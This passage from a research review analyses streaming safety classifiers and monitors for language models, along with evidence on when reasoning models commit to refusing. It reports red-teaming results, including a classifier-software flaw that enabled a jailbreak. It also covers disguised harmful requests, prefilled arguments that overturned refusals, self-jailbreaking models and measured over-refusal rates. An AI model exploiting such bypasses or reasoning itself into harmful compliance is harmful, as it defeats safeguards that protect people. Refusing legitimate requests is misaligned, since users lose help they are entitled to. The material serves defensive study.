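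The red teaming also exposed an error in the software surrounding the classifiers, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on this error.

### Reading the answer together with the prompt

A classifier that reads only the answer can't tell whether "Yes, the second one, and double the amount" is about a cake or a poison. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could exploit this gap, and replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier that reads the prompt and then the answer as it is written. Reading both also helps with disguised prompts, some of which become recognisable only once the model starts to respond. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's restatement of the disguised bomb request made the request recognisable to Haiku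 itself.

The exchange classifier cost half as much again to run as the older pair. To reduce the cost, the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front of it. The first stage reads everything but refuses nothing. It only passes suspicious exchanges to the second stage, so it can afford many false alarms. The average cost per exchange is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of traffic that reaches the second. In the first version, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and f was about 10%, for a total of 0.43 × c₂.

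The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe reads hidden states that the guarded model has already computed, so c₁ is almost zero. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the total is about 0.055 × c₂, or about an eighth of the previous total. Cunningham and colleagues report the same reduction.

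In tests on recorded attacks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two also made fairly different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. For an escalated exchange, the system computes

final log-odds = 0.55 × probe's log-odds + 0.45 × classifier's log-odds

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −3, the classifier's score slightly outweighs the probe's, and the combined score is −0.25, or a 44% chance of harm.

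The table compares the four designs. A high-risk attack is one that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first row | High-risk attacks found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
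| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction relative to the exchange classifier, which is about 29-fold relative to the older pair.

The evidence for greater security is weaker because so few attacks succeeded. There were 14 successful attacks on the first and last designs combined. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, then given the number of queries each received, there would still be about a 15% chance that at most one of those attacks was on the last design. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed some of the questions and rewards between tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but expert attackers outside the reward programme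 found universal jailbreaks against the two-stage version without the probe.

Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, but these figures also can't be compared directly, because the 0.38% figure, from 2025, came from a small sample and a different constitution. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused 0.073% of traffic, so the comparable fall is about a third. The figures count every refusal, including any that were correct.

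### One label for hundreds of verdicts

The labels in Anthropic's training data apply to whole exchanges, but the classifier has to score every token, so Sharma and colleagues trained it to predict the final label from each partial answer. Suppose half of the training answers that open with "Here is an overview of the process" are harmful. The classifier then does best by giving those words a 50% score, which is a reasonable forecast of the final label but an incorrect judgment of the words themselves.

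As a partial remedy, Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier on its highest score so far, because in use the system can't take back a stop, so a single high score decides the outcome. But if only the highest-scoring token counts, the classifier learns from just one token per answer, which can make training unstable. They therefore began with the score at each token and gradually shifted to the maximum.

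Cunningham and colleagues made two different changes for the probe. The first was to average its log-odds z over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_t₋₁ + … + z_t₋₁₅) / 16

Averaging the token scores prevents a single token with a very high score from getting an answer flagged. But it can also hide a short harmful passage. For example, four tokens at +6 and twelve at −2 have a mean of 0.

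The second change was to weight the training loss at each token by how strongly the probe already suspects harm there:

loss = Σ w_t × (−log of the probability given to the correct label at t)

w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s)

The sum in the second line runs over all positions s in the exchange. If the averaged log-odds at three points are −3, 0 and 3, the weights are 0.2%, 4.7% and 95%. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is only 0.09, because the probe was right at the third point, which has most of the weight, and calling the opening harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 2.93, a large penalty for a confident false alarm that would have cut off a good answer. With equal weights, the loss would be 1.26 in both cases.

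Each change lowered the success rate of recorded attacks, and using both lowered it further. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than shorter or longer ones.

### Rules for adding up the scores

When the system is in use, it replaces the sliding window with a leaky average, in which each new score counts for a fixed share and the influence of older scores fades. This needs only one stored number. Other systems accumulate evidence differently, and a short invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Positive scores suggest harm:

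| Rule and threshold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Stops at token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, 2 | −2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Count of scores of 2 or more, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Mean of the last three, 2 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 9 |
| Leaky average, 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0.13 | 1.06 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 2.63 | 9 |
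| Sum floored at zero, 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 8 |

The leaky average starts at zero and gives half the weight to the newest score:

A_t = 0.5 × A_t₋₁ + 0.5 × s_t

The floored sum adds each score but never falls below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_t₋₁ + s_t)

The spike at token 3 triggers the single-token rule. If every later score had been −1, only that rule would have stopped the answer. But if harm began at token 3, the other rules let five or six more tokens through. The thresholds are arbitrary, so the example can't show which rule is best. A fair comparison would adjust each threshold until all the rules stopped the same share of harmless answers.

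Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained the Streaming Content Monitor on labels for individual words. A language model first marked the harmful sentences in each answer. The researchers then labelled all the nouns, verbs and similar words in those sentences as harmful, so even "glass" or "stir" can be labelled harmful. The monitor stops an answer at the kth token it flags. As k rose from 1 to 10, precision (the share of alarms that were correct) rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall (the share of harmful answers caught) fell from about 99% to 91%.

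A count never goes down, so a long harmless answer is more likely to be cut off than a short one. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000, independently each time, and stops at the third flag. It would cut off about 0.4% of harmless 300-token answers and 58% of harmless 3,000-token ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard avoids this by acting only when two tokens in a row look unsafe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). In the example, with a threshold of 2, it would stop at token 8.

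The monitor also did less well on data other than its own. Its largest version had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 97 out of 100 for harmful answers on its own test set, but *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 74.5 on three other sets. Fang and colleagues also compared where the monitor stopped with the first harmful word that people had marked in 300 answers. Both the monitor and Qwen3Guard tended to stop before that word. Fang and colleagues, who were presenting a rival method, suspect that these systems react to isolated keywords. But they chose answers that contained clear harm, so the systems may instead have correctly anticipated it.

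### Unsafe stays unsafe

*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), another system from Alibaba, is a small network attached to the hidden states of the model it guards. Its policy is that once part of an answer is unsafe, the answer should count as unsafe from then on. In the example, if a score of 2 marks an answer as unsafe, everything from token 3 onward counts as unsafe, including the three low-scoring tokens that follow. The policy doesn't determine when the first alarm should come, so Kelp needs reliable scores at every token.

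It gets them partly from a memory that works like a leaky average with an adjustable leak:

new memory = (1 − g) × old memory + g × new evidence

The network learns to set g at each token. A strong sign of harm can overwrite the memory quickly, while ambiguous text changes it slowly.

The rest comes from training. Li, Wu and colleagues, like Anthropic, had labels only for whole answers. They trained Kelp to score the first ten tokens as harmless and the last ten according to the answer's label. In between, they penalised changes in the score, with an extra penalty whenever the estimated harm fell. This discourages such falls but doesn't rule them out.

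Results on one set of prompts show why the two parts need each other. The figures are F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Version | Judged by the last token only | Any token can trigger a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| With memory | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| With the new training | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| With both | 0.85 | 0.83 |

With memory alone, Kelp's final verdict was usually right, but its scores along the way were too unstable to act on. The assumption that answers go from harmless to harmful also has drawbacks, because it trains Kelp to ignore signs of danger in the first ten tokens and makes it harder for Kelp to lower its score when a later sentence shows that an earlier one was harmless.

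### Which rules resemble the human models

None of these papers compares its rule with models of human decisions, so the matches here are inferences. The single-token threshold appears to be extrema detection, the strategy that Stine and colleagues ruled out for all but one of their participants. The count accumulates evidence for only one side, because harmless tokens never reduce it. The leaky average gives older evidence less weight, as does the leaky competing accumulator that Turner and colleagues fitted to people's reversals, but the average has no second total competing with the first.

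The floored sum is the closest to drift-diffusion. It adds up evidence for and against harm and stops at a bound, but it has a floor where drift-diffusion has a second bound. Engineers call it CUSUM, for cumulative sum, and use it to detect when a process changes. Without the floor, the sum in the example would reach 5 at token 9 instead of token 8, and the delay would be much longer in a long answer. After 100 harmless tokens at −1 each, an ordinary sum is at −100 and needs 105 units of evidence of harm to reach the bound, while the floored sum is at 0 and needs 5.

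Each version suits a different task. In the 2009 experiment, the dots drift the same way for a whole trial, so early evidence stays relevant. An answer can turn harmful at token 101 even if the first 100 tokens were harmless, and the earlier evidence then makes the change harder to detect. This is closer to the rats' task, in which the faster-clicking speaker could switch without warning.

Like the probe in Any-Depth Alignment, the floored sum has no equivalent of the human change-of-mind bound. The classifier has no earlier choice of its own to reverse, because the guarded model is the one that has begun to comply.

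Kelp's policy rules out a change of mind, as the basic drift-diffusion model does.

### When scores repeat the same evidence

No other rule detects a change faster on average than CUSUM at the same rate of false alarms, at least when false alarms must be very rare. This result assumes that the scores are independent and that each is the correct log-odds contribution of its token. Scores from a language model are not independent, because each one usually depends on everything written so far.

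Suppose one passage raises the log-odds of harm by 1 and the next four tokens add nothing. A classifier that scores the whole answer so far would give 1 after the passage and 1 after each of the four tokens, because each score is already a running total. Adding the five scores gives 5, which counts the same evidence five times.

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured this overlap in a system that detects when a model starts making up facts. In accurate text, scores at neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.94. Over a long stretch, about 22 scores carried only as much information as one independent score. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a floored sum for catching errors in reasoning. The paper acknowledges that the method's formal limit on false alarms does not strictly hold for real text, partly because the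 scores depend on earlier ones.

Measuring false alarms per answer avoids the problem. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, take a set of harmless answers and choose the strictest threshold that satisfies

(false alarms + 1) / (harmless answers + 1) ≤ target rate

For 999 harmless answers and a target of 1%, the threshold may flag at most nine. Each answer counts once, however many of its tokens look suspicious, so correlation between the scores within an answer doesn't affect the guarantee. The guarantee does require future harmless answers to resemble those in the set.

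Schirmer and colleagues compared this single threshold with more elaborate tests that combine scores over time. On scores from a Streaming Content Monitor, the single threshold caught more harmful answers, and caught them earlier. On conversations scored by Llama Guard, one of the other tests caught the most, but the threshold was again faster. None of the tests could make up for weak scores. Detection was close to 100% with the monitor, which its makers had trained for that kind of data, but stayed below 80% with Llama Guard.

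If a classifier reads the whole answer so far at every token, it can accumulate evidence internally, so applying a threshold to each new score doesn't necessarily discard earlier evidence. Only the last step, comparing the score with the threshold, resembles extrema detection.

Itkin also estimated how much an explicit sum speeds up detection. With thresholds set to allow one false alarm per 100 accurate tokens, a simple scorer took 30.8 tokens to detect an invented passage, among those it detected. A better scorer, still judging one token at a time, took 17.9. Adding a floored sum to it cut the delay to 13.4. Improving the scores therefore shortened the delay nearly three times as much as adding the sum. All the detectors missed most of the invented passages at this setting, and the results might differ for harmful content.

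*SafeDream* (2026) applies a floored sum across the turns of a conversation. The case for it may be stronger there, because an attacker who builds up to a request gradually may never write one message that looks alarming. At each turn, the method takes the log-odds of harm, subtracts the average for harmless conversations, and adds the result to the sum. The sum stays near zero in ordinary conversations and grows when the log-odds stay above that average. Scores for successive turns could still overlap, for the same reason as scores for successive tokens.

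### Anticipating the rest of the answer

All of these rules are based on what the model has already written. Two recent systems also estimate what it will write next, but they use their estimates for opposite purposes.

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) introduces StreamGuard, which forecasts whether an answer will become harmful so that it can be stopped sooner. For each partial answer in the training data, four language models write four continuations each, and a separate classifier scores the 16 results. If 12 are clearly harmful and four clearly harmless, the partial answer gets a training target of 0.75. Copying the final label to every token would train a classifier to treat "The" as harmful whenever it opens a harmful answer. StreamGuard avoids this problem because most continuations of "The" are harmless, so its target is low.

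On 813 harmful answers, StreamGuard missed 4.9% and Qwen3Guard's largest streaming version missed 7.9%. Their false alarm rates were nearly the same on a test of harmless answers that look dangerous. But StreamGuard's forecast depends on which models write the continuations, and Kavumba and colleagues avoided models that refuse too readily. The forecast would often be wrong for a model trained to turn back after a harmful start, so StreamGuard might stop an answer that the model was about to abandon.

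*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasts to avoid stopping answers unnecessarily. A phrase such as "how to overdose" may set off a classifier even if the sentence goes on to discuss prevention. A fast classifier checks every token, but an alarm only triggers a slower check by a second version of the classifier. This version predicts a summary of what the answer will say next, reasons about the whole answer, and gives its own verdict. The system stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

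The researchers also changed how they trained the fast classifier. They took what it could learn from the reasoning examples and kept only the part that pointed in the same direction as ordinary safety training. These are average results with GPT-4o as the guarded model, over four kinds of attack and four sets of harmless requests that look dangerous:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Over-refusal |
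|---|---|---|
| Original fast classifier | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| New training only | 12.0% | 28.7% |
| Slower check only | 17.1% | 7.1% |
| Both | 12.5% | 7.2% |

The new training helps the system catch more attacks, and the slower check removes about three-quarters of the over-refusals. The check can only cancel the fast classifier's alarms, so it can't catch anything that classifier missed. It let slightly more attacks through, a difference of half a point.

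It is less certain that forecasting caused the improvement. Wang and colleagues never removed the forecast without also removing the reasoning, so a slower second check of the existing text might have worked as well. Anthropic's second stage also cancels alarms from the first without making an explicit forecast.

Unlike the other rules, FreoStream's slower check can reverse an earlier alarm. The guarded model keeps writing while the check runs, and the check may produce up to 1,024 tokens of its own. Unless the software holds back the new text, a user could read more of a harmful answer before the check finishes.

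## Reasoning models that settle before they deliberate

Most of the methods described so far catch harm in text that a user may already be reading. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the operator can hide that reasoning from the user. In principle, the model could start toward a harmful answer, detect the harm and refuse, and the user would see only the refusal.

OpenAI built a training method on this hope. Its paper *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes some earlier safety failures to models having to respond instantly. OpenAI gave a model the company's written safety policies with each request and collected reasoning that referred to them. It then trained the model on that reasoning with the policies removed, so that the model learned to recall them. In the published example, a user writes a request in a simple letter-substitution cipher. OpenAI's o1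 decodes it in its hidden reasoning, finds that the user wants to hide payments from the police, and refuses. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, had to write its disguised word in the answer itself.

o1 resisted more attacks than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. But the two models differ in training as well as in reasoning, so the comparison can't show which of these helped. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, came closer to isolating the reasoning. They varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini thought, without training either model against the attacks. In many tests, the attacks' success rate fell to near zero as the models thought longer.

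Some of those tests had an obvious right answer, such as when an attacker tried to make a model give 42 as the answer to a sum. The right response to harmful requests was less clear. One automated attack kept succeeding on a set of misuse prompts no matter how long the models thought. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, some of these prompts ask for information that is acceptable in certain contexts, so the attack could find a context in which the rules allowed an answer.

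### An outcome readable at the first token

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested the hope more directly in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (June 2026). They used four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They chose hard prompts because the models already did well on many standard tests. Most of the 2,500 harmful prompts were disguised requests, and most of the 2,885 harmless ones looked suspicious. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four classifiers judged it to be one.

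The researchers trained a linear probe to predict this verdict from the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a request the model will refuse higher than one the model will answer, was between 0.84 and 0.95. Guessing gives 0.5. The first word alone was almost no help in predicting the verdict. With harmful and harmless prompts mixed, the probe's AUROC was 0.90 to 0.97, but a probe can do well on a mixture just by telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

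When the researchers turned the scores into yes-or-no predictions, the probe was right 76–88% of the time, with refusals and answers weighted equally. The model therefore has a strong leaning at the first token, but the probe still gets some outcomes wrong.

The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end. During the reasoning, the hidden states of traces that ended in refusal became harder to distinguish from those of traces that ended in compliance, then separated again at the end. This dip could mean that the model reconsiders whether to comply. It could also mean that the hidden states mostly reflect whatever the model is writing about, which would make the two groups harder to distinguish even if the outcome never changed.

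### Cutting the reasoning short

To see when outcomes become fixed, Ri and colleagues had each model write eight reasoning traces per prompt. They cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If a share q of those answers are refusals, their measure of variation is

variance = 4q(1 − q)

With an even split, q = 0.5 and the variance is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the maximum. With q = 0.95, it is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19. If every answer were a fair coin toss, the variance for groups of eight answers would average 0.875, because eight tosses often split unevenly. When the researchers kept only 20% of the reasoning, the models' variance averaged less than 0.2, and it fell further as the researchers kept more.

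Some traces could still be undecided even when the average is below 0.2. If four-fifths of the traces gave unanimous answers and the rest split evenly, the average would be exactly 0.2.

A more serious limitation is that the measure shows whether answers from the same cut agree with each other, not whether they agree with the answer that the full reasoning would have produced. If every answer after 20% of the reasoning complied and every answer after 100% refused, the variance would be zero at both points, even though the model had changed its mind. The researchers also appear to have sampled answers directly from the shortened traces, without letting the model finish reasoning. The test therefore shows that a leaning is firm early on, but other evidence is needed to show that it lasts.

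Ri and colleagues compared answers with and without reasoning, using 32 samples of each per prompt. Depending on the model and the set of prompts, the majority outcome stayed the same for 70–97% of prompts. When it changed, reasoning mostly made Qwen3, Olmo and Phi more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and made GPT-OSS more likely to refuse both. No model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Forcing the models to keep reasoning past their natural stopping point made little further difference.

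Reasoning can change the outcome for up to 30% of prompts, but in these models it mostly changes how willing they are to answer and does not make them better at telling which requests to refuse.

### Wavering that rarely changes the answer

The reasoning often reads as if the model is weighing both sides. To check whether this affects the answer, Ri and colleagues took four traces for each of 500 prompts and had three large language models label every sentence as leaning toward refusal, toward compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, contained at least one swing between the two sides. The researchers cut these traces before and after each swing and sampled 100 final answers from each cut.

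About 74% of swings came after the outcome was locked, meaning at least 95% of the answers sampled before the swing went the same way. For example, a model might write that a request looks dangerous when it would almost always comply if it answered at that point.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Swings per trace | Swings per trace that shifted the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
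| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | 1.43 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | 0.32 | 0.09 |

GPT-OSS wavered least, but its swings were the most likely to affect the answer. About 28% had a statistically significant effect, compared with 8% of Qwen3's. When a swing had an effect, it nearly always pushed the answer in the direction the text implied. Genuine deliberation therefore happens, but only about once in every five to eleven traces. The labels are noisy, since all three labelling models gave the same label to only 64% of sentences. If some swings are mislabelled, the share that appears to have no effect is too high.

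Ri and colleagues then tried nine existing safety methods on the four models, and none reduced both harmful answers and over-refusal in any model. One method interrupts the reasoning every 32 tokens, prompts the model for a yes-or-no answer on whether the text is harmful, and discards the latest passage if the answer is yes. In Olmo, it cut harmful answers from 70.6% to 38.0% but raised over-refusal from 21.2% to 43.5%. In Qwen3, it changed almost nothing. The methods that intervene during reasoning also tended to reduce the number of swings, including the ones that mattered.

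### When the opening decides

Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 prompts whose outcome was still open when the reasoning began. Different reasoning traces for the same prompt led to different outcomes, while answers that followed the same trace nearly always agreed. The researchers kept the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and had the model write the rest of the reasoning and an answer ten times from each point. Unlike a test that cuts the reasoning short, this one lets the model change course later.

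In a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate the larger model's output), the variation often largely disappeared after a single sentence. For one request about identity theft, the model refused every time after an opening that described someone else asking the question. It nearly always complied after an almost identical opening that presented the question as something the model was trying to work out. Another opening of this second kind usually led to refusal, so framing can't be the whole explanation. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so both models may have learned these associations from DeepSeek-R1's output.

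For such prompts, the random choice of opening words can determine the outcome. Early evidence also had a lasting influence on people in the brightness experiments, but they saw that evidence on a screen, whereas the model writes its own opening.

GPT-OSS-20B behaved differently. On its own 32 prompts, the outcome settled gradually over the course of the reasoning.

*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families by tracking a refusal signal in their hidden states. On harmful requests, the two kinds of model were fairly similar while processing the prompt. The signal then dropped sharply in the reasoning models at the first token they wrote, usually something like "Okay" or "Alright".

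When the researchers forced the reasoning to begin with a safety-related word, harmful answers fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the distilled Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the distilled Qwen model. A trained token in the same position lowered them to 2.2% in Llama and 4.8% in Qwen, but raised over-refusal from 5.2% to 11.6% in Llama and from 13.2% to 37.2% in Qwen. Training a token for the start of the prompt instead gave no protection.

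The refusal signal collapses at the same token where Ri and colleagues could already predict the outcome. These findings are compatible because the signal's average level collapses, while a probe depends on differences between requests. If two requests have refusal signals of 5 and 3 and both signals drop by 4, they end at 1 and −1. The average has fallen sharply, but a probe can still identify which request the model is more likely to refuse.

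### Later changes of course

Some models do change direction late in their reasoning, though not always for the better. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes poorly aligned reasoning models that keep a strong refusal signal through most of their reasoning and lose it just before they answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop in this signal. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that models trained on harmless reasoning problems can reason their way into complying with openly harmful requests, partly by lowering their estimate of the harm.

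Other evidence also suggests that much can be undecided when reasoning begins. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), probes predicted whether the final answer would be safe. Their F1 score rose steadily from 50 out of 100 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 once the reasoning was complete.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared when four models commit to refusing. Three of them answer without reasoning and commit before the first word of the answer, so for these the aim was to find the layer of the network at which they commit. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the hidden state from one request into a matched request that was more or less harmful, then checked whether the refusal signal changed.

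In Llama 3.1, removing harmful content this way consistently lowered the refusal signal in earlier layers but not at layer 16, by which point the model seemed to have committed. In OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, removal still lowered the signal at the layer where the test measured it, so they committed there or later. The OLMo-3 result is based only on hidden states because that model rarely refuses.

The fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, could be made to reverse its decisions. When Reblitz-Richardson prefilled the model's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was dangerous, it refused all seven requests tested. With an argument that a harmful request was acceptable, it complied with six out of ten requests that it otherwise refused, and with five out of ten in a repeat. With samples this small, six out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 83%.

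Ri and colleagues found that GPT-OSS rarely changed course, and both results can be right. The model's reasoning can change its answer when prefilled with a strong enough argument, but in ordinary use the model has to produce that argument itself, and it may seldom argue hard against its initial leaning.

### Predicting a refusal and detecting harm

The first-token results seem to conflict with those for Any-Depth Alignment, the method that reinserts turn-opening tokens partway through an answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the hidden states of harmful and harmless conversations overlapped just after the prompt and became easier to separate as the answer grew. But Ri and colleagues could predict refusals well close to the point where Zhang and colleagues found the overlap.

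Ri and colleagues' probe learns to predict what the model eventually does with each request, while Zhang and colleagues' probe learns to predict whether each conversation is harmful. Suppose a model receives 50 openly harmful requests, 50 disguised harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, and refuses only the open ones. At the end of the prompt, its hidden states might show "refuse" for those 50 and "answer" for the other 150. A probe for behaviour would then be right every time, but a probe for harm would miss all 50 disguised requests, because the model's state looks the same for them as for harmless ones.

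*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately. At the last token of the user's instruction, hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, which is also the last of the tokens that open the model's turn, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. At this second position, the hidden states for harmful requests that the model went on to answer grouped with those for harmless requests.

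To check that these were different signals, the researchers asked the model whether harmless requests could cause harm. Pushing the hidden states in the "harmful" direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them in the "refuse" direction generally left the answer at "No", even though the same push could make the model refuse an ordinary request.

This suggests an explanation for the overlap that Zhang and colleagues saw, though neither paper offers it. Before an answer begins, the turn-opening tokens are in the region where Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that behaviour dominates. A disguised request that the model is about to answer would look harmless there. Several hundred tokens later, the answer contains harmful text, which gives the same tokens much more to respond to. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, similarly found that models can recognise harm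 in what they are writing even if they missed it in the prompt, but often too late to change course.

A probe for behaviour and a probe for harm could therefore both work as intended and still disagree, which would be useful. If the harm probe scores high and the behaviour probe predicts an answer, the model is about to comply with a request it represents as harmful. If the harm probe scores low on a disguised harmful request and the behaviour probe still predicts an answer, the model has not detected the harm, and stronger refusal training may not help. Researchers could test this by training both probes on the same hidden states and comparing them on harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. So far, the two kinds of probe have been compared only across different models and prompts.

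### Whether settling early is a fault

Ri and colleagues say that an outcome readable at the first token is not a failure in itself. Some requests are so plainly harmful or harmless that further reasoning would only waste time.

Models handle easy factual questions similarly. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and a 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS. On easy recall questions, probes could detect the final answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. On hard science questions, the written reasoning contributed more to the answer. Backtracking appeared almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift in the model's belief. Stopping once the probe predicted an answer with high confidence saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

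Early settling becomes a fault when the model settles on the wrong outcome and its reasoning doesn't correct it. The models were often wrong on the prompts that Ri and colleagues used. Qwen3 answered 87% of the harmful prompts, and GPT-OSS refused 45% of the harmless ones. The models wavered less often and less effectively than the difficulty of these prompts seemed to call for.

The cause of the errors is less clear. In the drift-diffusion model, a fast decision can come from strong evidence, a low bound or a starting point close to one of the options. A starting point shifted toward compliance would explain why nearly all of Qwen3's errors were in that direction. But the harmful prompts were mostly disguised, and a model that doesn't recognize a disguise has strong, misleading evidence that the request is fine. More deliberation would help with the disguise only if it led the model to restate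 or decode the request, as o1 did with the cipher. To overcome a shifted starting point, the model would have to use the extra deliberation to give fair weight to arguments against its first leaning.

### The strongest closed models

All four models in the main study are open and fairly small. Ri and colleagues found the same dip in the hidden states of a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, but did not report the resampling tests for that model. The largest commercial models may behave differently, and outside researchers can't probe them because their developers don't release the hidden states.

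*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It compared four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, with reasoning switched on and off, and their refusal rates changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. This fits the idea that reasoning seldom changes the outcome, but an overall rate can hide changes that cancel out. If reasoning turned 10% of answers into refusals and the same number of refusals into answers, the rate would stay the same. Comparing outcomes prompt by prompt, as Ri and colleagues did, would show whether this happened, without requiring access to hidden states.

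Size may also matter less than training. Of the four models in the study by Yamaguchi and colleagues, only GPT-OSS-20B was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies, using the method OpenAI developed for o1. It was also the one whose outcomes settled gradually, whose refusals could be overturned by argument, and whose swings most often affected the answer. If that training is the reason, large closed models trained the same way might deliberate more than the small open ones. But GPT-OSS also differs from the others in design and developer, and it refused more harmless requests than any other model that Ri and colleagues tested. A fairer test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with policy reasoning and one without, and compare how often each changes course for the better.

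## What an early refusal costs and what a late one costs

A model that refuses before writing anything shows the user no harmful text, but it has only the request to judge by. A model that refuses halfway through can also judge by what it has written so far, but the user may already have seen harmful text. People who change their minds during a hand movement face a related trade-off, because changing direction takes more effort the further the hand has travelled.

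### What turning costs a person

Burk and colleagues tested whether that effort makes people less willing to reverse. Four people did the moving-dots task with the two targets separated by 15, 30 or 45 degrees. A wider separation meant a longer detour for anyone who switched targets. In a fourth condition, the separation was 15 degrees and the robotic handle resisted movement across the gap. A virtual wedge near the starting point forced people to pass on one side or the other, so their first choice was always clear. Each person completed at least 2,004 trials per condition, after weeks of practice.

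With the narrowest separation and no resistance, people reversed their first choice on 1–5% of trials. Three of the four participants reversed less often as the separation grew, and the largest drop was about 90%. Adding resistance made no significant difference to how often they reversed, possibly because it was too weak. Neither separation nor resistance consistently affected the speed or accuracy of first choices, so the extra effort seems to have affected decisions only after people had committed to a choice.

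What changed after commitment is less clear. The paper's abstract attributes the drop to a stricter change-of-mind bound and a shorter deadline for using late evidence. But for the widest targets, the reported fits show that most participants needed less evidence to reverse, and reversed less often because they stopped using late evidence sooner. Burk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain whether the bound, the deadline or both caused the drop. The deadline may also have been shorter simply because each reach had to take between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, and a wide turn uses more of that time. The experiment may therefore have measured the effect of time as well as effort.

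### The race to stop

Unlike a reach, a key press can't be redirected partway through. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes how to use the stop-signal task to study how people cancel such an action. People press a left or right key as quickly as they can to match an arrow. On about a quarter of trials, a stop signal follows the arrow and they have to hold back the press. The software lengthens the delay between the arrow and the signal after each success and shortens it after each failure, until people fail about half the time.

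In the standard model, the arrow starts a "go" process, the signal starts a "stop" process, and the two race. The press goes ahead if

go time < delay before the signal + stopping time

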